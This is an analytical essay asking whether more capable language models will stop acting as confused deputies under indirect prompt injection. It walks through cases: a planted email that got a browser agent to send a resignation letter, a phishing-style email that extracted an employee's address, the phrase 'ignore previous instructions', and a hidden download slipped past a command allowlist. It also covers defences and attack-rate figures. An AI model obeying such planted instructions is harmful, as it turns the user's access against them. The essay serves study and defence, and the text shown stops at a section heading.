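# Whether more capable language models will stop acting as confused deputies

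## The confused deputy, prompt injection and how attacks are counted

An AI agent is a language model that can act for its user through tools, for instance by sending email, running code or operating a browser. It reads web pages, files and messages written by strangers, who can plant instructions in them. An agent that obeys a planted instruction lets the stranger use its user's access to mailboxes, documents or bank accounts. Such an agent is a confused deputy, an older term in computer security for a program that holds legitimate authority and ends up using it for someone who lacks that authority.

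Researchers and developers disagree about whether better models will stop obeying planted instructions. Some think they will, because models obey now only because their judgment is still too weak or too little trained (the "capability deficit" view). Others think the problem will persist at any level of capability, because it follows from how language models work or from what agents are for (the "structural flaw" view). The idea of a confused deputy comes from an accident with a compiler in the 1970s.

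### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file in its own directory. The staff gave the compiler a licence to write in that directory so that it could update this file, but the licence covered every file there, including the company's billing records.

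A user who had learned the name of the billing file then gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write to the directory and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

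Hardy considered and rejected the obvious fixes. Limiting the compiler's output to the user's own directory would block people with good reason to write elsewhere. Barring output to the compiler's own directory would block users with legitimate access to files there. Protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the list would need extending whenever a new one appeared. He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its own licence, but no way to specify which to use for a given write.

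*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Such authority applies to everything the program does, whoever prompted the action. The paper compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open automatically for recognised people. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way, since a program requests a file by supplying the file's name and no credentials.

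The classic remedy is a request that carries its own permission. Tymshare first tried something weaker, a system call with which a program could switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred design replaces file names with unforgeable tokens, each of which both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write there. The compiler holds one token for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. For debugging output it uses whatever token the user hands over, and a user who has no token for the billing file has no way even to refer to it. (Security engineers call these tokens "capabilities", a word that in this usage has nothing to do with how able an AI model is.)

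Miller and colleagues point out that a program with separate keys can still go wrong if it tries each key in turn until one works. It has to remember what each key is for, so it must know the context in which it received the key. A conventional program can keep such records exactly, but it is much less clear whether a language model can.

### How an agent ends up in the compiler's position

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words (not the permission tokens of Hardy's design). An agent's input comes from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt with standing instructions, the user types a request, and the agent's tools return content such as a web page or the text of an email. Software joins all of this into the one sequence that the model reads.

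Developers do divide the sequence, using role tags to mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these tags also signal privilege. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should use text from a tool as information, never as a command. But the tags are only a convention that the model learns to follow in training. An operating system blocks a forbidden write whatever the program's purpose, whereas nothing in the model's input format blocks an instruction that arrives under the wrong tag, so the model has to give the tag its due weight every time.

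The agent's permissions stay the same throughout a task. A browser agent that works in its user's logged-in session has the user's access both when it reads the request and when it reads a stranger's page. If it then sends an email, the mail service sends the message because the session is valid. This is ambient authority as Miller and colleagues define it, and it is usually far wider than the task requires, just as the compiler's licence covered far more than one statistics file.

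Prompt injection differs from the Tymshare case in two ways. At Tymshare, the person running the compiler misdirected it, while an agent's user is the victim and the attacker only has to get text in front of the agent. The compiler also could not have noticed anything odd about the file name, since it had no understanding of billing or of what users normally want, whereas an agent can read a suspicious email and may recognise it as an attack. This second difference is the main reason to think the capability-deficit view may be right.

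### A resignation letter in place of an out-of-office reply

In December 2025, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which gives a worked example of an attack on the agent mode of its browser Atlas. In this mode, a model views pages, clicks and types as the user would. The attacker was another language model, which OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses in the agent.

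The attacker placed an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. The email had no effect until later, when the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on that request, the agent came across the email, which put the email's text in the model's input alongside the user's request. The agent treated the email's instructions as authoritative, sent the resignation and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

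Each of Hardy's elements is present. The sender of the planted email had no access to the user's account, but the agent had full use of it. The action was wrong only because it was the sender's idea and not the user's, and a mail service has no reason to refuse a message to the chief executive that comes from the user's own session. Sending email was part of the agent's job, so a rule against sending any would have made it useless for much ordinary office work.

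Hardy's remedy would have helped here, at least in principle. An agent permitted only to save one automatic reply could not have resigned on anyone's behalf. OpenAI similarly advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites when the task allows it, and to prefer specific requests to ones like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". But people want agents partly for broad requests, where nobody can list the necessary permissions beforehand.

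### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The first public examples were much simpler. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained instructions to ignore its directions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead. It did so even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Jon Cefalu with that report.

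Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form, a visitor can type in a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped language models could likewise take instructions in one parameter and data in another, but he pointed out that one GPT-3 model already did this and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 he had added a note that the separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

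In Goodside's examples, a user submits the hostile text to an application as input, which is called direct injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this kind of attack, the attacker plants instructions in content that the application is likely to retrieve, instead of submitting them to the application. They found that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser when the user let it read the page. They also foresaw email assistants that would read a malicious message and forward it to others, spreading it like a computer worm. The confused-deputy problem in agents mainly involves indirect injection, so "injection" alone means the indirect kind from here on.

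A jailbreak is an attempt by the model's own user to make it break its rules, for instance by explaining how to synthesise a drug. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. On his definitions, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. A jailbreak typically asks for something the model should give to nobody, so the model can recognise it from the content of the request, but an injection may ask for something ordinary, such as an email to the user's employer, and then the model has to work out where the request came from. The literature uses the terms more loosely. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, so a published figure for "prompt injection" can include users attacking their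 own model.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Ye and colleagues, for example, gave an agent access to a command line and a local file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page. The page hid a fake user command to send the secrets away. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success whenever the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. This standard form of injection succeeded in 0–2% of attacks on the OpenAI models they tested, except for the small model gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%.

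These are rates per attempt. Even a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out vulnerability, since an agent with a true rate of 3% would resist all of 100 independent attempts about one time in twenty.

The success rate per scenario can differ greatly from the rate per attempt on the same data. Suppose a tester builds ten scenarios (an inbox, a shared document, a code repository and so on) and makes ten attempts in each, and five of the 100 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. If all five successes are in the inbox scenario, the rate per scenario is 10%. If they are in five different scenarios, it is 50%. In the first case, the agent has one serious weakness that its developer might fix, while in the second it is vulnerable in half the scenarios tested.

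Testers who report success within *k* attempts specify how many tries the attacker gets, and count the scenarios in which at least one of the first *k* attempts succeeds. In the invented example, both agents would be expected to score 5% at *k* = 1, but 10% and 50% respectively at *k* = 10. Real attackers can seldom be limited to one attempt, because someone who can send one email can usually send ten, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number sent.

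Measuring attacks also requires defining the attacker's goal. OpenAI remarks that most earlier automated testing turned up simple failures, such as a particular string in the output or a single unintended tool call, whereas its own attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Success rates for these two kinds of goal are not interchangeable. Strict goals also make weak models look more resistant to injection than they are, because an attack counts as failed if the agent obeys an injected instruction to upload data but fails to complete the upload. A rate also applies only to the surface where someone measured it, meaning the setting in which the agent is attacked, such as coding, browsing, computer use or tool calls.

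Results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. Many benchmarks replay a fixed set of recorded attacks, which makes models easy to compare but tests them only against known tricks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the model or defence under test. In September 2022, for example, Goodside proposed putting the text for translation inside quotation marks in a fixed format, and GPT-3 then translated his original attack into French instead of following it. Brian Mastenbrook responded with a text that imitated the format, supplied a finished translation and gave new instructions for "the next translation", which the model followed. A benchmark containing only Goodside's original attack would have recorded the defence as completely successful.

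OpenAI's automated attacker does the same thing at scale. It proposes an injection, runs it against a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack several times before finalising it. Outsiders do not see that reasoning, so this attacker has at least one advantage over most real ones. Ye and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that human testers and adaptive attacks routinely approach 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

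An attack's success rate also depends on which defences were in place. After finding the new attacks, OpenAI trained the Atlas model to resist them and strengthened the safeguards, meaning the defences outside the model's weights. These include monitoring, extra safety instructions in the model's input, and requests for the user's confirmation before the agent sends an email or completes a purchase. Testing the whole product measures the user's risk but reveals little about the model's judgment, because a filter may have removed the injection before the model read it. A test without safeguards isolates the model but overstates the danger to a user who has them. OpenAI's post reports no success rate of either kind, so the resignation letter shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked.

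### Zero, negligible or a floor

The disagreement is about whether, as models become more capable, the success rate of injections might fall to zero, fall to a negligible level, or stop falling while it is still high enough to matter.

Zero would mean that no attacker, however patient, could find a working injection on any surface. No finite number of tests can prove this, so a claim of zero has to rest on an argument about how the system works. A negligible rate would mean that working attacks still exist but are too rare or too hard to carry out to matter. What counts as negligible depends on what the agent can do, since a rate that is tolerable in an agent that summarises news may be ruinous in one that moves money. A floor would mean that the rate stops falling at a level that still matters, however capable the models become.

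The capability-deficit view predicts that the attack success rate will fall to zero or a negligible level, while the strong form of the structural view predicts a floor below which it will not fall. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, which amounts to a bet that the rate will become negligible. Because this bet concerns models' judgment, the most direct evidence is the success rate of adaptive attackers who have many attempts against a model without safeguards.

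## The case that more capable models will outgrow the problem

On the capability-deficit view, an agent that obeys an injection is like a gullible new employee whose judgment should improve with ability and training. Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu state this view most clearly in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Early attackers could add commands to a Wikipedia article, and models that visited the page would often follow them. Shadwell and Spânu write that models have become "less vulnerable to this kind of suggestion" as they have become smarter. They expect a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering, or manipulation by deceit, better than a human in the same job.

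### From better judgment to fewer hijacked agents

The reasoning behind that expectation can be set out in four steps:

1. An injection usually asks for something the user would not want, and what the agent has read usually contains signs of this.
2. Noticing the signs takes an understanding of the user's task, of where the text came from and of what its writer is probably trying to achieve.
3. Models get better at this kind of understanding as they become more capable, and developers can also train it directly.
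4. Agents should therefore obey injections less and less often.

Shadwell and Spânu describe an attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant to a new employee process. One email read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, with role descriptions to finish and budgets to check. It also claimed that the user's assistant was fully authorised to process employee profiles, and it instructed the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing.

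Somebody who knows how offices work could see through this email. The sender of a message has no authority over another person's assistant, and researching a hiring process doesn't require sending out anyone's home address. But the email contains no obvious phrase like "ignore previous instructions". Shadwell and Spânu report that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss such attacks, because catching them is as hard as catching a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. The agent has some of that context because it has the user's request, so a good enough model could catch what the filter misses.

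The argument also makes two assumptions that are not in the four steps. A model must be disposed to act on its suspicions, since it might notice that an instruction is suspicious and follow it anyway, and attackers must not improve as fast as models do. The word "usually" in step 1 also matters, because a planted instruction to install a certain software package may look exactly like something the user would want. Even a model with excellent judgment would then have little evidence that the instruction was planted.

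### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Developers try to instill the right disposition with instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that prompt injections work because models give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's system prompt. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To fix it, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on examples that mix instructions of different rank.

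In some of these examples, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked one, and the model should follow both. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed them at different ranks, then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In other examples, the lower-ranked instruction conflicts with the task or is unrelated to it, and the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen that instruction. In one of these, the system prompt asks for the main verbs in some sentences, and the supplied text tells the model that it is now a greeting bot and should output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is "are, output", because those are the main verbs in the supplied text.

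To defend a model against indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues trained a second model to insert instructions into search results and rewarded it when it misled the first. They then trained the first model to answer as it would have without the inserted text. At this stage they treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. They said this needed refining, since a page can contain useful directions, such as where to click for a basketball score.

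Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, including injections in the output of tools other than the browser. The second result supports the capability-deficit view more strongly, because a model that had only memorised known attacks would have gained little against new kinds. However, the trained model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues thought it was "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

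A more recent version uses rewards instead of example answers. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each task begins with a simple high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi". An attacker model writes a lower-ranked message designed to break the rule, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on the result. A short Python program then checks whether the final response kept the rule, and the model gets a reward only if it did. The rules are easy to follow when nobody interferes, so a failure nearly always means the model handled the conflict badly.

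A model could score well on many such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the model's score for helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

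The training tasks dealt with words, formats and secrets, and none involved protecting a mailbox. Even so, the trained model resisted every attack in a fixed OpenAI set of agent injections similar to the resignation email, up from 44% before training. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, its resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on the training tasks and revise their attempts as they went. The testers succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original model and 12% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). The researchers then trained an attacker model against the finished GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate started low but climbed during its training.

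Guo and colleagues express the ranking as a formal rule. Going from the highest-ranked source to the lowest, the model keeps a set *B* of acceptable responses. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that source *i* permits, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that overlap contains any response, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if it is compatible with everything ranked above it. This rule handles a planted message that contradicts the system prompt, but many injections don't contradict anything. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a web page hasn't forbidden the agent to forward an email. If the page tells the agent to forward one, the rule, read literally, would allow it unless someone had prohibited it. To block the instruction, the model must infer that the user wanted only a summary. Ranking the sources doesn't supply that inference, so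 the capability-deficit view still needs step 2, understanding what the user is trying to do.

### Training against an automated attacker

For Atlas, OpenAI trains the agent on attacks that aim at realistic harm in a browser. It built the automated attacker behind the resignation letter from a frontier model and trained it by reinforcement learning, so that the attacker improves through its own successes and failures. OpenAI chose this method because an attack on a browser agent can take many steps, and only the end shows whether the email or bank transfer went through. The loop has four stages:

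1. The attacker refines an injection over repeated runs against the simulated agent.
2. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, with priority for those that currently succeed. The agent should learn to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task.
3. OpenAI releases the retrained agent to users. It also studies the records of successful attacks for ways to improve monitoring and other safeguards.
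4. The search starts again on the updated agent, and OpenAI can add techniques that it has seen real attackers use.

This loop is OpenAI's answer to the worry that attackers will keep pace. OpenAI acknowledges that the attacker becomes more capable as the underlying models do, so progress strengthens both sides. It hopes that a developer can find attacks before outsiders do, because the developer can see the agent's private reasoning, knows the defences and has a lot of computing power. It reports that the attacker discovered strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. This is some evidence for the hope, but an outsider needs only one strategy that the loop missed, and the result doesn't show how many there are.

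Anthropic described related training for its browser agent when it released Claude Opus 4.5. The company places injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for identifying malicious instructions and refusing to comply, even when the instructions look authoritative or urgent. Wallace and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answering as if the injection were absent, whether or not it had recognised an attack. Rewarding recognition as well comes closer to the judgment that step 2 requires.

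Anthropic also scans untrusted content with classifiers and employs human testers. It says human security researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. If so, training against an automated attacker will leave gaps that a skilled person can find, at least until automated attackers catch up.

### Reasoning before acting

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or use a tool. This could plausibly help against prompt injections, because a model that first restates the user's request has a chance to notice, before it acts, that a new instruction came from a web page and doesn't serve the task.

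Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. In one experiment, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained the correct answer and several injected instructions to output "COMPROMISED". As the researchers allowed more reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings, although they had not trained the models on these attacks or told them what form an attack might take. This strongly supports the capability-deficit view, since a model with the same weights obeyed the injections less often when it reasoned for longer. The researchers note that making models larger, by contrast, had done little for robustness. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that open-source reasoning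 models also generally resist injections better when they reason for longer.

However, the injection in the OpenAI experiment was easy to recognise because "COMPROMISED" is never a sensible answer to a factual question. Zaremba and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on topics where the limits of acceptable help were ambiguous. The attacker could usually find an innocent-sounding version of the request within a few attempts, and longer reasoning made little difference. The restructuring email is ambiguous in much the same way. Another attack induced the model to think less, which made it easier to fool.

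Zaremba and colleagues list what is needed for a model to respond safely under attack. There must be a specification of what is allowed, and the model must be able to parse its input into separate parts, know the specification, and apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim that reasoning helps with the last of these and make no claim about the others.

Later comparisons are less favourable to reasoning. The table gives attack success rates per attempt, without safeguards, with thinking on and off. The first three rows come from the system card, or report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the others come from its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The attackers and scenarios vary, so the useful comparison is between the two figures in each row.

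| Model | Surface | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Coding | 18.3% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
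| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 3.70% | 4.30% |

With thinking turned on, injections succeeded less than half as often against Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly twice as often in browsing. Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar reversal between coding and computer use. For Opus 5, thinking raised some rates and lowered others, but only slightly. Anthropic does not explain the reversals. A longer chain of reasoning may also give a well-written injection more chance to influence the model, but these figures cannot test that. The results do show that reasoning is not a dependable defence, and that a model's training and the setting it works in can matter more.

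### Vanishing, negligible or still shrinking

People who think greater capability will reduce the problem differ considerably in how much they claim. No developer or researcher appears to defend the strongest claim, that the problem will vanish. The closest is a headline in The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, above a news report that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. According to the report, that result depended on safeguards that scan incoming content and block dangerous actions. Anthropic had written of Opus 4.5 that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

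A more moderate claim is that the problem will become negligible. Anthropic says it is aiming for a future in which agents can handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk". OpenAI similarly wants an agent as trustworthy as a security-aware colleague. But these are goals, and both companies intend to reach them with safeguards as well as better models.

Shadwell and Spânu come closer to forecasting how the model itself will behave, though a model that resists deception better than a human can still be deceived sometimes. They add that relying on such a model is "not always feasible or cost-effective", and many agents will presumably run on cheaper ones. Although they are the clearest advocates of the view, they would not rely on the model's judgment alone. They advise designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm.

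The most cautious claim is that the problem will keep shrinking. OpenAI expects its loop to reduce real-world risk over time but doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, takes a similar position. In January 2026, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* called general safeguards impossible with "today's LLMs". In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* maintained that prevention is impossible in the general case, but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

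A defender of the structural view could accept that much, so the real dispute is over the claim that the problem will become negligible.

### Judging a request without a formal boundary

The most common objection is that a language model cannot tell data from instructions. Willison, commenting on the paper by Zaremba and colleagues, called the mixing of the two in one stream of tokens the "original sin" of language models. He pointed out that the first item on the researchers' list, parsing the input into separate parts, is what makes injection so hard to solve. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise reports the common diagnosis that models have no mechanism for making the distinction, but its remedy is further training, with a five-level hierarchy.

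Those who hold the capability-deficit view can reply that a model can judge a request well without formally separating data from instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes injection as a type of social engineering and says that OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. A human assistant reads the employer's notes and strangers' letters in the same language, and nothing in the grammar marks which to obey. The assistant decides by considering who wrote each one, what the writer wants and whether the employer would want it done. The January post on Schneier on Security suggests studying what stops even an overworked fast-food worker from handing over the cash drawer. The post presents this as something today's models lack, but on the capability-deficit view they could acquire it.

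Even a formal boundary between instructions and data would not be enough. A user may ask an agent to set up a program by following the instructions in a downloaded file, which requires the agent to act on text that arrived as data. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could avoid injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but that this would make it much less useful. Hardy's compiler kept code and data apart and received the name of the billing file as data, yet it still used its authority for the wrong person. Something has to determine whose purpose an action serves. Hardy wanted permission tokens to do this, whereas the capability-deficit view relies on the model's judgment.

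The comparison with human judgment has limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's analogy with online scams misleading, and there are at least two reasons to be wary of it. An employee can usually tell the manager's voice from a stranger's letter before considering what either says, while a model must work out the source from tokens that an attacker can partly imitate. People also vary, so a scam that fools one employee may fail on the next, whereas an attacker who finds one working injection can use it against every copy of an agent. Anthropic points out in the Opus 5 system card that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. An agent that errs no more often than a careful person could therefore do far more damage.

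## The case that the flaw is structural

People who call prompt injection a structural flaw may be making any of three claims. The first is that a language model has no separate channel for instructions. The second is that an agent is useful only because it acts on what it reads. The third is that attackers keep searching until they find something that works. Writers often treat these as one claim, but a new architecture might fix the first problem without fixing the other two, and attackers would keep searching however well a model judged what it read.

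### What a parameterised query does

The architectural claim starts from the contrast with SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and its program builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition, so the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
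```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer. A parameterised query has a placeholder where the visitor's text would go:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The program sends the visitor's text separately from the SQL command, so the database searches for a customer named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. Programmers still leave SQL injection holes quite often, according to Atomic Object's *Your AI “Guardrails” Are Just Suggestions*, but once someone finds one, a patch closes it for good.

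Willison (2025) used the comparison with SQL injection to answer people who say that no security fix is perfect, so a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having. He replied that parameterised queries protect his systems completely, and that if he makes a mistake in applying them, he can correct it and be fully protected again. If they were only 99% effective, he argued, nothing people do online with relational databases would be safe. His argument depends on one repair covering every possible input. A developer who trains a model against a reported injection cannot be sure that the model will resist the same request in different words.

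### The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a detailed version of the architectural claim on 8 December 2025. The writer was its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. (The NCSC does not disclose most of its staff's surnames.)

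David C grants that the two attacks look alike. A recruiter's system might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line saying to approve it for interview. If the model obeys, it has executed data as an instruction, as the shop's database did. But he thinks the comparison is dangerous, because security staff who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix.

That fix works because a database engine already distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. Some ARM processors similarly tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the separation. David C argues that a language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can try to detect injections, mark which text is data or train models to give instructions priority, but in his view they are trying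 to "overlay" a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

Designers can repair a classical confused deputy. Hardy proposed doing this by giving the compiler a way to specify which authority it was using. David C argues that no equivalent repair exists for a language model, which he suggests thinking of as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

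In one passage he says the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere, writing about current models, he says only that there is "a good chance" it will never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection. The weaker wording fits his argument better, because he describes how models process text today, and this doesn't prove that a boundary learned in training must fail.

Most of his practical advice assumes that some injections will succeed. He says designers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the agent can use, and then limit those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code whose decisions don't depend on a language model. He recommends marking external text as data, which makes attacks harder, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims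 to "stop" prompt injection. Organisations should log what the agent does, because an attacker will probably need several tries and failed tool calls may give early warning. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology for the system.

One rule he likes, from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent in OpenAI's example would have lost its authority to send the user's email as soon as it read the stranger's message, so it could not have sent the resignation letter. But it also could not have replied to any email it had read. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

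Deterministic safeguards, which are code outside the model, apply their rules consistently, but they can also fail if a rule is wrong. In March 2026 Willison described an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, which could run the command `cat` without asking its user because `cat` normally just displays files. The attacker hid a download inside a `cat` command, and the agent ran it. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, says that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

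### Whether a model can learn the missing boundary

One objection to the architectural claim is that models learn many distinctions that their input format doesn't mark. For example, a capable model rarely mistakes the words of a French sentence for English, even though nothing labels them as French. Training might similarly teach models to distinguish commands from data, and the gains from instruction-hierarchy training suggest that it does to some extent.

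Ye and colleagues give the best evidence that the distinction is still weak. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag around a given token from a model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put real users' messages inside the tag for tool output. In all four models they tested, the writing style outweighed the tag, and the probe still classed the messages as user text, with an average probability of 76–88%. It never gave tool output more than 20%.

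This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attacks, an agent summarising a web page came across a command to send away a secret file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and some versions just said that what followed came from the user. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text.

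Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks mostly through memorization. A model may have learned that requests for a secrets file are suspicious without detecting that a particular request came from a web page. Developers then have to anticipate every new attack pattern. The training also interferes with legitimate requests, because a model that treats uploads in general as suspicious will treat its own user's request for one the same way.

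However, these measurements show what four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had learned, not what the architecture permits. The probe could identify the tags around neutral text, so the models' internal states do contain some information about the tags, and different training might make models rely on it more. Ye and colleagues call the failure structural, but they leave open how design and training could produce a robust boundary, and they leave larger models to future work.

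Researchers can change the architecture too. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding whether it appears in a command or on a web page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data its own embeddings. It splits each data token's list into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The surrounding software decides which tokens count as data, so an attacker cannot change the marking by imitating a tag.

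Zverev and colleagues applied this rotation to six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks, without examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with the usual embeddings, plus special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the command or the data, and gave a high score to models that followed it only in the command. The rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in text, and from 45% to 36% on another.

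*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, claims that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". ASIDE weakens that claim because it is such a mechanism, at least for small models and fixed sets of attacks. But ASIDE only marks data and doesn't prevent the model from following commands in it. The model still has to learn from examples how to treat rotated tokens, and the attacks that still succeed show that it sometimes treats them as commands. A database running a parameterised query doesn't have to learn this distinction. The architectural claim therefore still holds for guarantees, since neither training nor ASIDE provides one. Whether it also implies a high rate of successful attacks is an empirical question.

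### An agent has to act on what it reads

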